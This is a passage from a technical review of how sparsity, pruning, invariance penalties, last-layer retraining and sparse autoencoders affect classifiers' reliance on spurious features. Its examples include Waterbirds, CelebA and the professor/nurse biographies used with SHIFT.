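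Worst-group accuracy, which here means accuracy on blond men, fell from about 37% to 32%, so pruning harmed the group that already had the lowest accuracy. It's less clear that the pruned networks relied more on gender. Greater reliance on gender should have made them recognise blond women more often, but they recognised them less often. The gap between the rates at which they missed blond hair in men and in women also narrowed slightly, from 43.6 to 41.1 percentage points. The pruned networks seem to have become worse at detecting blond hair in general.

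The damage from pruning also depends on the method. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that networks with up to 90% of their weights removed may show no added bias. Its training procedure included extra fine-tuning and global pruning, which ranks weights across the whole network instead of within each layer.

Pruning may be more useful for finding problems than for fixing them. Hooker and colleagues suggest that a person could review the images on which pruned and unpruned networks disagree. On CelebA, rare attributes were overrepresented among these images, and finding the images required no labels for gender or age. However, the reviewer would still have to work out which feature misled the network.

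### Reconciling the two results

Differences in training objective explain most of the conflict. A limit on parameters makes a network fit the training data less closely, and its errors tend to fall where they add least to the loss. Errors on a rare subpopulation add very little in ordinary training but a great deal when that subpopulation is upweighted, so a small network trained with upweighting reaches a lower loss if it does not rely on the proxy.

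Hooker and colleagues trained on CelebA in the ordinary way. Their network missed 62.65% of blond men even before pruning, consistent with Sagawa and colleagues, who found an error above 50% at every model size without upweighting. Pruning therefore began with a network that relied heavily on gender, and nothing in the objective discouraged that reliance.

The networks also differed in how much they could memorise. The pruned network was a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, so even 5% is more than half a million. That may be enough to memorise many of the 1,387 blond men in the training set, whereas the network of width 1 could not fit all of them.

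A direct test of the memorisation argument would be to prune a network trained with upweighting until it can no longer fit every training image. If the argument is right, the network's worst-group accuracy should then rise. Neither of Hooker's studies combined pruning with upweighting.

### Neurons that memorise exceptions

Sagawa and colleagues inferred memorisation from the difference between training and test errors. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) tried to locate it inside a network. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds without upweighting, then switched off up to three neurons, choosing those with the largest weights or those to which the loss was most sensitive. (A "neuron" here is a channel, which detects a pattern anywhere in the image.) Training accuracy changed by at most 2.15 points for the common combinations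 of bird and background, but by up to 11.96 points for the rare ones.

If a neuron only memorises training images, switching it off should change training accuracy but not test accuracy. For waterbirds on land, switching off the three neurons with the largest weights changed training accuracy by 10.7 points and test accuracy by 0.3. This fits the hypothesis, but 10.7 points is only six of the 56 training images in that subpopulation. For landbirds on water, switching off the same number of neurons changed training accuracy by 1.6 points and test accuracy by 2.2, which doesn't fit.

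Memorisation also explains only part of this network's errors, because it correctly classified just 47.8% of landbirds on water in the training images, compared with 35.7% in the test images.

You and colleagues then used pruning during training. Before each pass through the data, they copied the network and switched off 0.01% of the copy's neurons, again those with the largest weights or the greatest sensitivity. They trained the original network to predict the label and to match its features for one altered version of an image to the copy's features for another. This discourages the original from depending on the few neurons that the copy lacks.

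Choosing neurons by weight raised worst-group accuracy from 64.0% to 80.9% on Waterbirds and from 47.0% to 55.6% on CelebA. A vision transformer, a different type of network, also improved on both datasets.

Sparsity is at most an indirect cause of these gains, because the final network keeps all its neurons and only the temporary copy loses any. The gains also depended on using squared error as the loss for the labels. With the usual cross-entropy loss, Waterbirds accuracy rose to only 71.3%, less than half of the full improvement. You and colleagues varied the share of neurons removed from the copy but report no run with an intact copy, so the contribution of pruning itself is unknown.

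Their results also suggest a reason ordinary magnitude pruning might not help. It deletes the smallest weights, but the neurons they associate with memorisation have some of the largest, so it would probably keep those neurons.

### Large learning rates

The learning rate sets how far each training update moves the weights. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that networks trained with large learning rates relied less on spurious features and were also easier to prune. Most of their datasets were artificial. In one, each image contains a dim digit, which determines the label, and a brighter digit, which matches the label in 97.5% of training images.

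They generally trained each network until it classified every training image correctly, then tested it on images in which the proxy was unrelated to the label. To measure how easily a network could be pruned, they deleted between 10% and 90% of its neurons after training and recorded how much of its test accuracy remained. Both measures rose with the learning rate until training became unstable. A transformer trained on CelebA and Waterbirds showed the same pattern in worst-group accuracy.

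The learning rate mattered more in larger networks. On coloured handwritten digits, where colour was the spurious feature, the best and worst learning rates differed in accuracy by about 4 percentage points for a simple network, 23 for a ResNet-18 and 31 for a ResNet-50. The harm that Sagawa and colleagues attributed to size may therefore depend partly on how people train large networks.

Barsbey and colleagues explain the effect through the loss. Networks learn the easy proxy early in training at any learning rate, but large updates make the weights grow faster, so the predictions become extreme. If a prediction based on the proxy leads by a margin of k, the cross-entropy loss is

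log(1 + e⁻ᵏ) when the proxy is right

log(1 + eᵏ) when the proxy is wrong

Suppose the proxy is wrong for 2.5% of the images. These exceptions produce about 30% of the total loss at a margin of 2 and about 98% at a margin of 6, so at the larger margin nearly all of the gradient comes from them. The effect resembles upweighting the exceptions, but it requires no labels for the proxy and acts early, perhaps before the network has memorised them. In the experiments, final accuracy correlated very strongly with the exceptions' peak share of the loss during training.

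Sparsity appears to accompany the improvement here rather than cause it. Barsbey and colleagues did not prune the networks during training, but measured afterwards how easily they could be pruned. Some learning rates were large enough to improve both accuracy and ease of pruning but too small to make the network's activations sparser. They conclude that sparse activations are an effect of large learning rates and not how those rates improve accuracy.

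Their set-up also makes the core feature easier to rely on than in the memorisation argument, because they assume that it predicts the label perfectly in training. A network that uses it therefore has nothing to memorise. Where the core feature is noisy, as in Sagawa and colleagues' simulations, the extra pressure from the exceptions could lead a network to memorise them instead of relying on the core feature.

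### Penalties on the representation

*Elastic Representation*, the 2025 paper whose comparison with weight decay came up in the discussion of sparse last layers, penalises the features that a network computes. During training, the method collects the features from the layer before the last in a matrix with one row per image. The singular values of this matrix, s₁, s₂ and so on, measure how strongly the features vary along each of a set of independent directions. The penalty is

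λ₁(s₁ + s₂ + …) + λ₂(s₁² + s₂² + …)

The sum of the singular values is the nuclear norm, and the sum of their squares is the square of the Frobenius norm. The penalty works like the elastic net but acts on directions instead of single weights, so it can reduce the number of directions along which the features vary. A single direction can still combine a bird's shape with its background, so removing directions does not necessarily remove individual features.

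The table shows worst-group and average accuracy in per cent for networks trained without upweighting.

| Penalty | Waterbirds: worst, average | CelebA: worst, average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0, 97.1 | 45.0, 94.8 |
| Frobenius norm only | 78.0, 89.0 | 43.9, 95.5 |
| Nuclear norm only | 78.8, 89.6 | 44.1, 95.5 |
| Both | 79.8, 89.5 | 52.6, 95.5 |
| Weight decay on the last layer | 78.9, 89.7 | 44.8, 95.8 |

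Sparsity probably did not cause the improvement on Waterbirds. The Frobenius norm and weight decay only shrink values, yet each gave most of the gain from the full penalty. All four penalties also lowered average accuracy by seven or eight points. The figures without a penalty come from earlier papers, so part of the difference may be due to the training set-up.

The CelebA result is more favourable to the combined penalty, since neither norm helped by itself. It comes from three training runs per method, and the single-norm results varied by four or five points between runs. Adding the penalty to the strongest existing method in the comparison, which uses subpopulation labels, improved worst-group accuracy by 0.1 points on Waterbirds and 0.4 on CelebA.

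In a simulation from the same paper, where the core and spurious features were known in advance, an absolute-value penalty set 68% of the spurious features' weights to zero, but also 49% of the core features' weights. Adding a squared penalty reduced these shares to 56% and 35%. In a new environment, squared error was 63.9 without a penalty, 12.8 with the absolute-value penalty, 13.6 with the squared penalty and 11.8 with both. Shrinking weights therefore greatly reduced the error, but setting them to zero had no clear further benefit, since the three penalised results had standard errors of about 4.

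The penalty may also work on CelebA without reducing reliance on gender. Strengthening either part of it raised accuracy for both blond men and blond women, and lowered it for men and women with other hair colours. If the penalty mainly weakened reliance on gender, it should have raised accuracy for blond men and lowered it for blond women. The trend reversed when the researchers cut the images of people with other hair colours to about 1% of their original number. The penalty seems instead to shift predictions towards whichever hair colour is rarer in the training data.

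## Sparsity guided by subpopulations or environments

The sparsity limits in the preceding sections mostly let the training data determine which features or parameters to keep. A developer can also supply information about which features are unstable, such as subpopulation labels or a division of the data into environments, meaning parts collected under different conditions. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that no method can reliably find the core features without such information or an extra assumption.

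Their example has a yes-or-no label and two features, the shape and colour of a handwritten digit. The table gives two ways the data could have arisen, with the share of examples in which each feature matches the label.

| Case | Shape matches | Colour matches |
|---|---|---|
| Shape is the core feature | 75% in both environments | 80% in one, 90% in the other |
| Colour is the core feature | 80% in one, 70% in the other | 85% in both environments |

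Mixing equal amounts of data from the two environments gives the same mixture in both cases. A method that uses only the mixture will therefore select the same features in both cases and be wrong in at least one. A sparse model limited to one feature would use colour both times, because colour matches the label more often overall.

### Refitting the last layer on balanced data

The simplest way to use subpopulation labels is to refit the last layer on data in which the proxy no longer predicts the label. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) call this deep feature reweighting in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. The method depends on the network having already learned the core features, so they first tested whether it had. Replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey raised worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7% for a network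 trained on a version of Waterbirds with the usual skew, and from 38.4% to 94.0% for one trained on data in which the background always predicted the label. Both networks could recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

The procedure is as follows:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the skewed training data.
2. Freeze the feature extractor and discard the last layer.
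3. Take held-out data with subpopulation labels. Keep every example from the smallest subpopulation and a random sample of the same size from each of the others.
4. Compute and standardise the features of these examples, and fit a new last layer to them by logistic regression with an L1 penalty.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random samples, and average the weights.

They choose the penalty strength by fitting the layer on half of the held-out data and measuring worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refit the layer on all of the held-out data.

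Deep feature reweighting raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by about four points on each. The results were comparable to those of group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced along with Waterbirds. Group DRO needs a subpopulation label for every training example, while deep feature reweighting needs labels only for the held-out data.

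### Separating the balanced data from the penalty

Kirichenko and colleagues also ran the procedure without the L1 penalty, so we can estimate how much of the gain came from sparsity. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.9 | 46.9 |
| Refitted on balanced held-out data, no L1 penalty | 87.7 | 86.0 |
| Refitted on balanced held-out data, L1 penalty | 92.9 | 88.3 |
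| Refitted on balanced training data, L1 penalty | 90.2 | 80.7 |

Most of the improvement came from the balanced data. Refitting without the penalty achieved about 70% of the full improvement on Waterbirds and about 95% on CelebA. The penalty added 5.2 points on Waterbirds and 2.3 on CelebA.

Even these smaller gains may not all be due to sparsity. On Waterbirds the new layer is fitted to 2,048 features with only about 500 examples, so an unpenalised fit can easily pick up chance patterns. A squared penalty would also restrain such a fit without setting any weights to zero, but the comparison here is only between an L1 penalty and none. Averaging the weights also makes the final layer less sparse, because it uses every feature that any of the ten fits selected. On CelebA the averaging mattered about as much as the penalty, since a single fit reached about 85% and the average of three reached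 88.6%.

In two further experiments, Kirichenko and colleagues reduced reliance on a proxy without an L1 penalty. In the first, they refitted the last layer of an ImageNet classifier with a squared penalty on 45,000 images that combined objects with random backgrounds. On test images of the same kind, the share of predictions that matched the background instead of the object fell from 14.8% to 11.2%. In the second, they refitted the last layer with no penalty on images whose textures had been replaced by those of paintings. When shape and texture pointed to different classes, the original network based 21.4% of its decisions on shape, and the refitted one 34.0%. Accuracy on ordinary images dropped from 76.0% to 65.1%. When the refitting data also included ordinary images, accuracy dropped only to 74.5%, and the share of decisions based on shape still rose to 30.6%.

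The result also depends on whether the feature extractor was trained on the examples used for refitting. On CelebA, refitting on balanced training data instead of held-out data gave results 7.6 points worse. Kirichenko and colleagues explain this by the memorisation problem described in the discussion of model size: the extractor has fitted the rare training images, so the features of those images no longer resemble those of new images from the same subpopulation. When they removed all blond men from the extractor's training data and then used those images to refit the last layer, worst-group accuracy was 89.0%, higher than with an extractor that had trained on them.

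Refitting can't supply core features that the extractor never learned. Without pretraining on ImageNet, the method reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds, whose training set is too small to teach a network much about birds. Retraining also failed on one set of artificial images, where the core feature was whether a photograph showed a car or a truck, but an easily learned digit matched the label in every training example.

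### How heavily to weight rare examples

Balancing the data by discarding examples is wasteful, and the obvious alternative is to keep them all and give the rare ones more weight. If a class makes up 20% of the data, the conventional weight for its examples is 80/20, or 4. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that this is too low when a last layer has many features for the number of examples. With d features, n examples, a minority share of p and a majority share of q, the weight that equalises the error on the two classes is

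q/p + (q/p − 1) × δ / (2p − δ), where δ = d/n

With p = 0.2 and one feature for every five examples, δ is 0.2 and the weight is 4 + 3 × 0.2/0.2 = 7. The correction disappears as the number of examples grows. If δ reaches 2p, the minority class has the higher error at every finite weight. The derivation assumes squared-error loss and features normally distributed around each class's mean.

The formula suggests that a limit on features could help weighting to work by reducing the number of dimensions the layer can use. For a minority of 1%, it requires more than 50 examples per feature, or over 100,000 examples for a layer with 2,048 features. Stromberg and colleagues found that three directions contained 99% of the variation in their network's features on CelebA, and if d is 3, about 150 examples are enough. They used d = 3 to set the weights for classifying hair as straight or not, with straight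 hair making up 21% of the data. With 20 examples, the formula gives a weight of about 5.3 instead of 3.8, and worst-class accuracy was much better with the larger weight. As with the penalties on the representation, though, limiting the number of features is not the same as limiting the number of directions.

In this theory, weighting examples works better than discarding them, because discarding leaves fewer examples per feature. Kirichenko and colleagues found the opposite on CelebA. Their procedure that discards examples reached 88.3%, while sampling the four subpopulations equally often from the held-out data, which amounts to using the conventional weights, reached 67.7%. Conventional weights that were too small for a 1% minority could explain part of the gap, but the two versions also differed in their penalty and averaging. The theory covers rare classes and does not model a proxy,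 so applying it to blond men is an extrapolation.

### Invariant risk minimisation

If the data comes from several environments, a developer can look for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, trains a feature extractor Φ so that a single classifier w on top of it is the best possible one in every environment at once. A background that matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another fails this test, because the best classifier would trust it more in the second. Checking the condition exactly is difficult, so the practical version, as Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, give it, fixes w at 1 and minimises

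sum over environments e of: Rₑ(w∘Φ) + λ × ‖gradient of Rₑ(w∘Φ) with respect to w‖²

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. The gradient is zero if no small change to the classifier would lower the loss in that environment.

Lin and colleagues tested IRM on coloured digits, using the two cases from the opening example. The link between the proxy and the label was reversed in the test data. With the true environments, IRM scored 66.4% when shape was the core feature and 84.7% when colour was. EIIL, which infers environments from the errors of an ordinary model, scored 67.2% and 17.8%. It seems to have treated shape as the core feature both times.

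### Masks that exclude every proxy

IRM as described does not limit the number of features. Lin and colleagues connect it to feature selection by asking which mask, a list of features to keep and drop, gives the lowest value of

shared loss + λ × (shared loss − separate loss)

The shared loss is the loss of the best single classifier for all environments, and the separate loss is the loss when each environment has its own best classifier. The difference in brackets is the invariance penalty, which is zero when the kept features have the same relation to the label in every environment.

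For the case in which shape is the core feature, the possible masks give these values with cross-entropy loss:

| Features kept | Shared loss | Invariance penalty | Total, λ = 10 | Total, λ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Shape | 0.562 | 0 | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| Colour | 0.423 | 0.0100 | 0.522 | 0.722 |
| Both | 0.354 | 0.0085 | 0.440 | 0.611 |

The best mask keeps both features at λ = 10 but only shape at λ = 30. The change occurs at about λ = 24.

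In general, a mask that contains a proxy has some minimum invariance penalty, while better prediction can reduce its loss by at most the loss of a model with no features. A large enough λ therefore excludes every mask with a proxy. Among the remaining masks, the one with all the core features has the lowest loss. In the example, the general bound on λ is 0.693/0.0085, or about 81, which is safe but higher than necessary. λ also has an upper limit, because a very large value would magnify small errors in fitting the classifiers until they outweighed the benefit of a core feature.

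The proof needs five assumptions:

- The classifier is flexible enough to come close to the best possible prediction from any set of features.
- Adding another feature to a proxy never makes the invariance penalty vanish.
- Every feature adds some information about the label that the others lack.
- The core features have the same relation to the label however the method divides the data into environments.
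- For every proxy, at least one available division changes its relation to the label.

The last two assumptions are the hardest to satisfy, and Lin and colleagues show that, under assumptions like the others, the method needs both. If the proxy is equally strong in every environment, the best mask will include the proxy. For example, a bird classifier trained on photographs from two countries would still learn the background if 95% of waterbirds were on water in both countries.

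The proof doesn't use a limit on the number of features. The mask drops the proxies and keeps every core feature, however many there are. This avoids the problem with many weak core features, where a tight limit kept the proxy and dropped the features that offset it. But the theorem requires inputs in which core and spurious features are already separate or mixed only linearly. Lin and colleagues have no guarantee for a general nonlinear feature extractor, such as a deep network that starts from pixels.

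### Inferring the environments

When data has no environment labels, ZIN divides it using auxiliary information about each example, such as when or where a photograph was taken. A small network learns the division that makes the invariance penalty as large as possible, while the main model learns features that keep the penalty small.

On CelebA, the task was to recognise smiling faces. Lin and colleagues selected the data so that gender predicted the label. Neither ordinary training nor ZIN had access to gender labels. The auxiliary information was up to seven other annotations, such as youth, blond hair and glasses.

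| Method | Training accuracy | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.0% | 47.6% |
| ZIN, one annotation | 90.6% | 47.6% |
| ZIN, four annotations | 83.6% | 63.5% |
| ZIN, seven annotations | 83.1% | 67.3% |
| IRM, with gender labels | 81.3% | 75.0% |

The gain depended on the quality of the signal. One annotation did not help, while seven recovered about 70% of the improvement that IRM achieved with the gender labels. The feature extractor was an ordinary ResNet-18 with no sparse mask, so the theorem does not cover this experiment.

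The auxiliary information must not be a cause or an effect of the label, or core features may appear unstable, so choosing it takes some knowledge of how the data arose. High cheekbones, one of the seven annotations, may break this rule because smiling lifts the cheeks. In another experiment, on recognising types of land from satellite data, ZIN reached 66.1% accuracy on a new continent when it used location and 62.5% when it used climate. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to climate containing information about the type of land.

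### Adding sparsity to an invariance penalty

Sparse IRM, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2022, adds a sparsity constraint to IRM. Lin and colleagues describe it as a response to overfitting, the main reason IRM works poorly with large networks. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any environment, so the invariance penalty is close to zero whatever features the network uses. Limiting the features makes such a fit harder. Sparsity has the same function here as the small network in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, which helped only when combined with upweighting.

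Dulce Rubio, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *RELand*, combined sparse feature masks with IRM to estimate landmine risk in Colombia. Their model scores squares of land 500 metres wide from features such as altitude and distance to rivers and coca crops. Only 1.6% of the squares in their data contained mines. Demining organisations will use the model mainly in unsurveyed areas, where features that worked in surveyed areas may fail. Dulce Rubio and colleagues use IRM to make the model work equally well in areas with and without records of past explosions, and the sparse mask to give experts a list of important features to check. They report that the model outperformed several baselines in tests on separate regions.

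Lai and Wang's variant of IRM also uses an L1 norm, but applies it to the gradients in the different environments rather than to feature weights, so it doesn't make the model sparse. Standard IRM squares the size of the gradient in each environment and then averages the squares, while their version averages the sizes and then squares the average. If the gradients in two environments have sizes of 0 and 2, the standard penalty is 2 and theirs is 1. If both have a size of 1, the two penalties are equal. Their version is therefore more tolerant of a sharp change confined to a few environments.

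On the smiling task, with features from a pretrained network, the variant raised IRM's worst test accuracy only from 80.8% to 81.2% when both had gender labels. IRM's standard deviation was about one point, so this difference could be chance. Without gender labels, the corresponding version of ZIN showed a clearer gain, from 76.2% to 81.5%. Lai and Wang also prove that minimising the worst-case loss over all environments requires the penalty strength to vary with the feature extractor, whereas IRM normally uses a fixed value.

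### Pruning with a signal about the proxy

Ordinary magnitude pruning lowered accuracy on blond men in CelebA. Several methods instead guide pruning with information about which examples or features involve the proxy, to try to find a subnetwork that does not rely on it. The best known are contrastive weight pruning, SFP, REST and PRUSC.

| Method | Signal about the proxy | Pruning step |
|---|---|---|
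| Contrastive weight pruning | Examples that contradict the proxy, found with a deliberately biased model | Learns which weights to keep, with extra weight on those examples and a term that draws examples of the same class together |
| SFP | Very low training loss, taken as a sign that a proxy is at work | Weakens the parts of the network that carry the suspected features |
| REST | Extra weight on examples that contradict the proxy | Keeps the network sparse throughout training |
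| PRUSC | Clusters in the network's features, which stand in for subpopulations | Keeps a subnetwork that places examples of the same class together even if they come from different clusters |

All four assume something about how a proxy behaves, such as that examples sharing it will form a cluster or that the network will fit them easily. Lin and colleagues' impossibility result implies that no such assumption can be right for every dataset. If the core feature were easier to learn than the proxy, a method that uses low loss to identify the proxy could remove the core feature instead.

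PRUSC worked best on CelebA when it pruned 40 to 50% of the network, and accuracy collapsed when it pruned more than 70%. This would happen if the first connections pruned were mainly those that carried the spurious feature, while later ones also carried the core feature. The pattern is also evidence against the idea that sparser networks are inherently safer.

Measuring what pruning contributes would require applying the same signal to an unpruned network. Contrastive weight pruning and REST both upweight examples that contradict the proxy, which can improve worst-group accuracy without any pruning. In the last-layer experiments, the clearest available comparison of this kind, the signal accounted for most of the gain.

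Single-weight model editing, a 2025 method, corrects a trained network by changing one weight. It treats the examples of a class that show the proxy as a hidden subclass, and adjusts the weight to suppress that subclass as strongly as the user chooses while leaving other predictions almost unchanged. Its developers report results competitive with methods that retrain the network. The edited network is as dense as before, so any reduction in its reliance on the proxy comes from knowing what to change.

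## Entangled representations and sparse autoencoders

A limit on the number of features can remove a proxy cleanly only if some feature encodes the proxy and little else. Handwritten features often meet this condition because a person defined each one. The units a deep network learns often don't, because one unit may respond to several unrelated properties and one property may affect many units. Limiting a model to 20 units therefore doesn't limit it to 20 properties.

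### More properties than units

A common explanation is superposition. On this account, a network represents each property as a direction in the space of its units' values, and it has more directions than units. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of a language model reading the word "Canada". Its internal state might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". Because they outnumber the units, the directions can't all be at right angles, so some overlap. This does little harm if each input has only a few of the properties.

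Here is an invented example with two units and three properties of a photograph: webbed feet (the core feature), water in the background (the proxy) and poor lighting (irrelevant to the label). Each property is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the three directions are 120° apart:

unit 1 = 0.87 × feet − 0.87 × water

unit 2 = 0.5 × feet + 0.5 × water − 1 × poor lighting

Suppose that all waterbirds have webbed feet and no landbirds do. In good light, the units have these values:

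| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | 0.58 × unit 1 + unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Landbird on water | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Landbird on land | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If 95% of the training photographs have the usual background, a model limited to one unit will keep unit 2, because unit 1 is zero in all of those photographs. The model then has half as many units, but it still gives the proxy as much weight as the core feature, so a waterbird on land and a landbird on water get the same score.

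A classifier that uses both units can do better by combining them so that the two contributions from water cancel, as in the last column of the table. This leaves a perfect score in good light, although poor lighting now lowers the score by 1 because the units overlap. In this example, the limit on units prevents the model from cancelling the proxy.

A limit on the number of units the last layer uses is even weaker if the earlier layers are still training. They can compute the whole score, including the proxy's contribution, and pass it on through a single unit. The last layer then satisfies even a limit of one unit, while the model relies on the proxy as much as before. Training could move a proxy into whatever units remain, although one of the experiments below shows that this does not always happen.

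### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the separate properties. It is a small network that developers train, without labels, on the internal values of a larger one. If x is the list of unit values for one input, the TopK version works as follows:

1. The encoder gives every latent a value: z = W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc.
2. The TopK rule keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero: a = TopK(z).
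3. The decoder adds up the directions of the remaining latents, each multiplied by its value: x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec.
4. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to reduce the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖².

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, and together the columns form the dictionary. The dictionary usually has many more columns than there are units, so that each property can have its own latent.

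The TopK rule limits how many latents can be active at once, so an SAE does not remove any proxies by itself. Someone has to delete latents or fit a sparse layer that uses only some of them. The same applies when developers build SAEs into reward models.

Some sparse autoencoders use an L1 penalty on the latents' values instead of the TopK rule. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so complicated inputs can use more latents than simple ones, and the average number of latents per input can be a fraction such as 1.8.

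### A cap that is too low

In the two-unit example, a correct dictionary has one latent for each of the three properties. With k = 2 it can reproduce all four kinds of photograph exactly. With k = 1 it has to represent a waterbird on water with either "feet" or "water" alone, which leaves a squared error of 0.75. A latent for "webbed feet on water" would reproduce that photograph exactly. If 95 of 100 waterbirds are on water, replacing the "feet" latent with this blended one lowers the total error from about 71 to about 4, so training would favour the dictionary that combines the core feature with its proxy.

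Chanin and Garriga-Alonso demonstrated this effect in simulations, where they knew the true properties. In the simplest one, five properties were each present 40% of the time, so two were present on average. One property tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an average of two active latents recovered all five. They then lowered the average to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution. The SAE moved away from that solution during training, and the latents for the other four properties each came to include part of the shared one. When the correlations were negative, these latents included a negative amount of it instead.

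The larger simulation had 50 randomly correlated properties, about 11 of which were present at once. The researchers trained SAEs that averaged 5, 11 and 18 active latents. The SAE with 11 recovered every property. With 18, some latents blended properties, but many were still correct. With 5, every latent was affected, and those for the most common properties were the worst.

The low cap and the correlations caused the blending. Superposition did not, because the directions in these simulations were all at right angles. With five active latents, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the 50 true properties. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when the cap is too low, small changes that blend properties reduce the correct dictionary's error. A developer who chose between SAEs by their error at the same cap would reject the correct one.

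An SAE whose cap on active latents rose gradually from 2 to 11 during training still had many blended latents at the end, whereas one whose cap fell from 20 to 11 recovered the true properties.

These results matter for spurious features because a proxy and a core feature are correlated in the skewed data, so an SAE with too low a cap may combine them in one latent. Anyone deciding whether to delete that latent must then either keep part of the proxy or lose part of the core feature. The risk depends on the SAE's training data, which is often broader than the classifier's training data. In a varied collection of photographs, webbed feet and water should be less strongly correlated than in Waterbirds.

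Nobody knows how many properties a real language model has. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore measured how similar the latents' directions were, because blending makes the directions more alike. In two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the similarity rose sharply when the average number of active latents fell below about 200. Simple classifiers built on a few latents also did best at around 200. Many public SAEs have averages below 100, so they may well contain blended latents. The measure is better at ruling out a cap that is far too low than at finding the best one, since for some models the similarity hardly changed over a wide range of caps.

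### Deleting latents from a text classifier

SHIFT is the best-known attempt to remove a proxy with an SAE. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested it on a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses using short professional biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

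SHIFT has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss on the training data would change if each latent were zero, and list the latents with a large effect.
2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each listed latent and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. If desired, train the classifier again on the same data with those latents still at zero.

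The researchers judged 55 of the 67 latents on the list irrelevant. Many of the 55 promoted words associated with women in biographies of women. The table gives results on the balanced test data in per cent. If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match gender about 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Agreement with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
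| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons deleted, chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 latents deleted, chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT removed nearly all of the reliance on gender without any examples of male nurses or female professors. Deleting neurons worked much less well, even though the researchers used gender labels to choose them. Hardly any neurons made sense to a human reader, so the researchers could not apply the SHIFT procedure to neurons. These results are good evidence that the latents separated gender from profession better than the network's neurons did.

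Retraining did not restore the reliance on gender, even though gender still predicted the training labels perfectly. But in Enouen and Galhotra's study of concept-bottleneck models, ordinary retraining replaced the deleted concept "forest" with "bamboo". SHIFT may have avoided this kind of substitution because it deleted so many gender-related latents that no good substitute was left, and because the remaining information about profession was enough to fit the training data.

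The experiment was an easy case in some ways. Gender leaves obvious traces in a biography, such as "she" and "her", and the researchers had built the dataset and knew which proxy it contained. The language model, Pythia-70M, is tiny by current standards. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) reports that deleting latents also helped with the larger Gemma-2-2B, and that a single TopK SAE can be enough, whereas Marks and colleagues had used SAEs at many places in the network. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares SHIFT with other methods on the same biographies, which remain a standard test.

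### Deleting latents in CLIP

Results with images have been weaker. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) used CLIP, which classifies a photograph by finding the description that fits it best. They ran tests on Waterbirds and on a version of CelebA that reverses the usual roles, making gender the label and blond hair the proxy.

They divided the training images by whether the proxy was present and compared each latent's average value in the two sets. They then zeroed every latent whose average was higher with the proxy by more than a threshold, which they chose on validation data using either a strict or a relaxed rule. Under the strict rule, they chose the threshold that gave the best overall and worst-group accuracy together. Under the relaxed rule, they allowed the other subpopulations to lose up to four points. The table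 shows the best worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Original | Latents deleted, strict | Latents deleted, relaxed | Neurons deleted, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.8 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 80.6 |
| Waterbirds | 22.4 | 24.6 | 36.6 | 22.4 |

Deleting latents worked better than deleting neurons, but the strict gains were small. The CelebA percentages differ by steps of 1/180, which suggests the worst subpopulation had 180 test images and the strict gain came from six of them. Each figure is also the best of twelve layers and several SAEs, so selection probably accounts for some of the improvement. Deleting random latents on CelebA improved the result by at most two images.

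On Waterbirds, CLIP still misclassified almost two-thirds of the worst subpopulation under the relaxed rule. Choosing the latents requires labels for the proxy. A developer with such labels could instead refit the last layer on balanced data, which helped far more in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, although they used a different network. Joseph and colleagues did not compare the two approaches.

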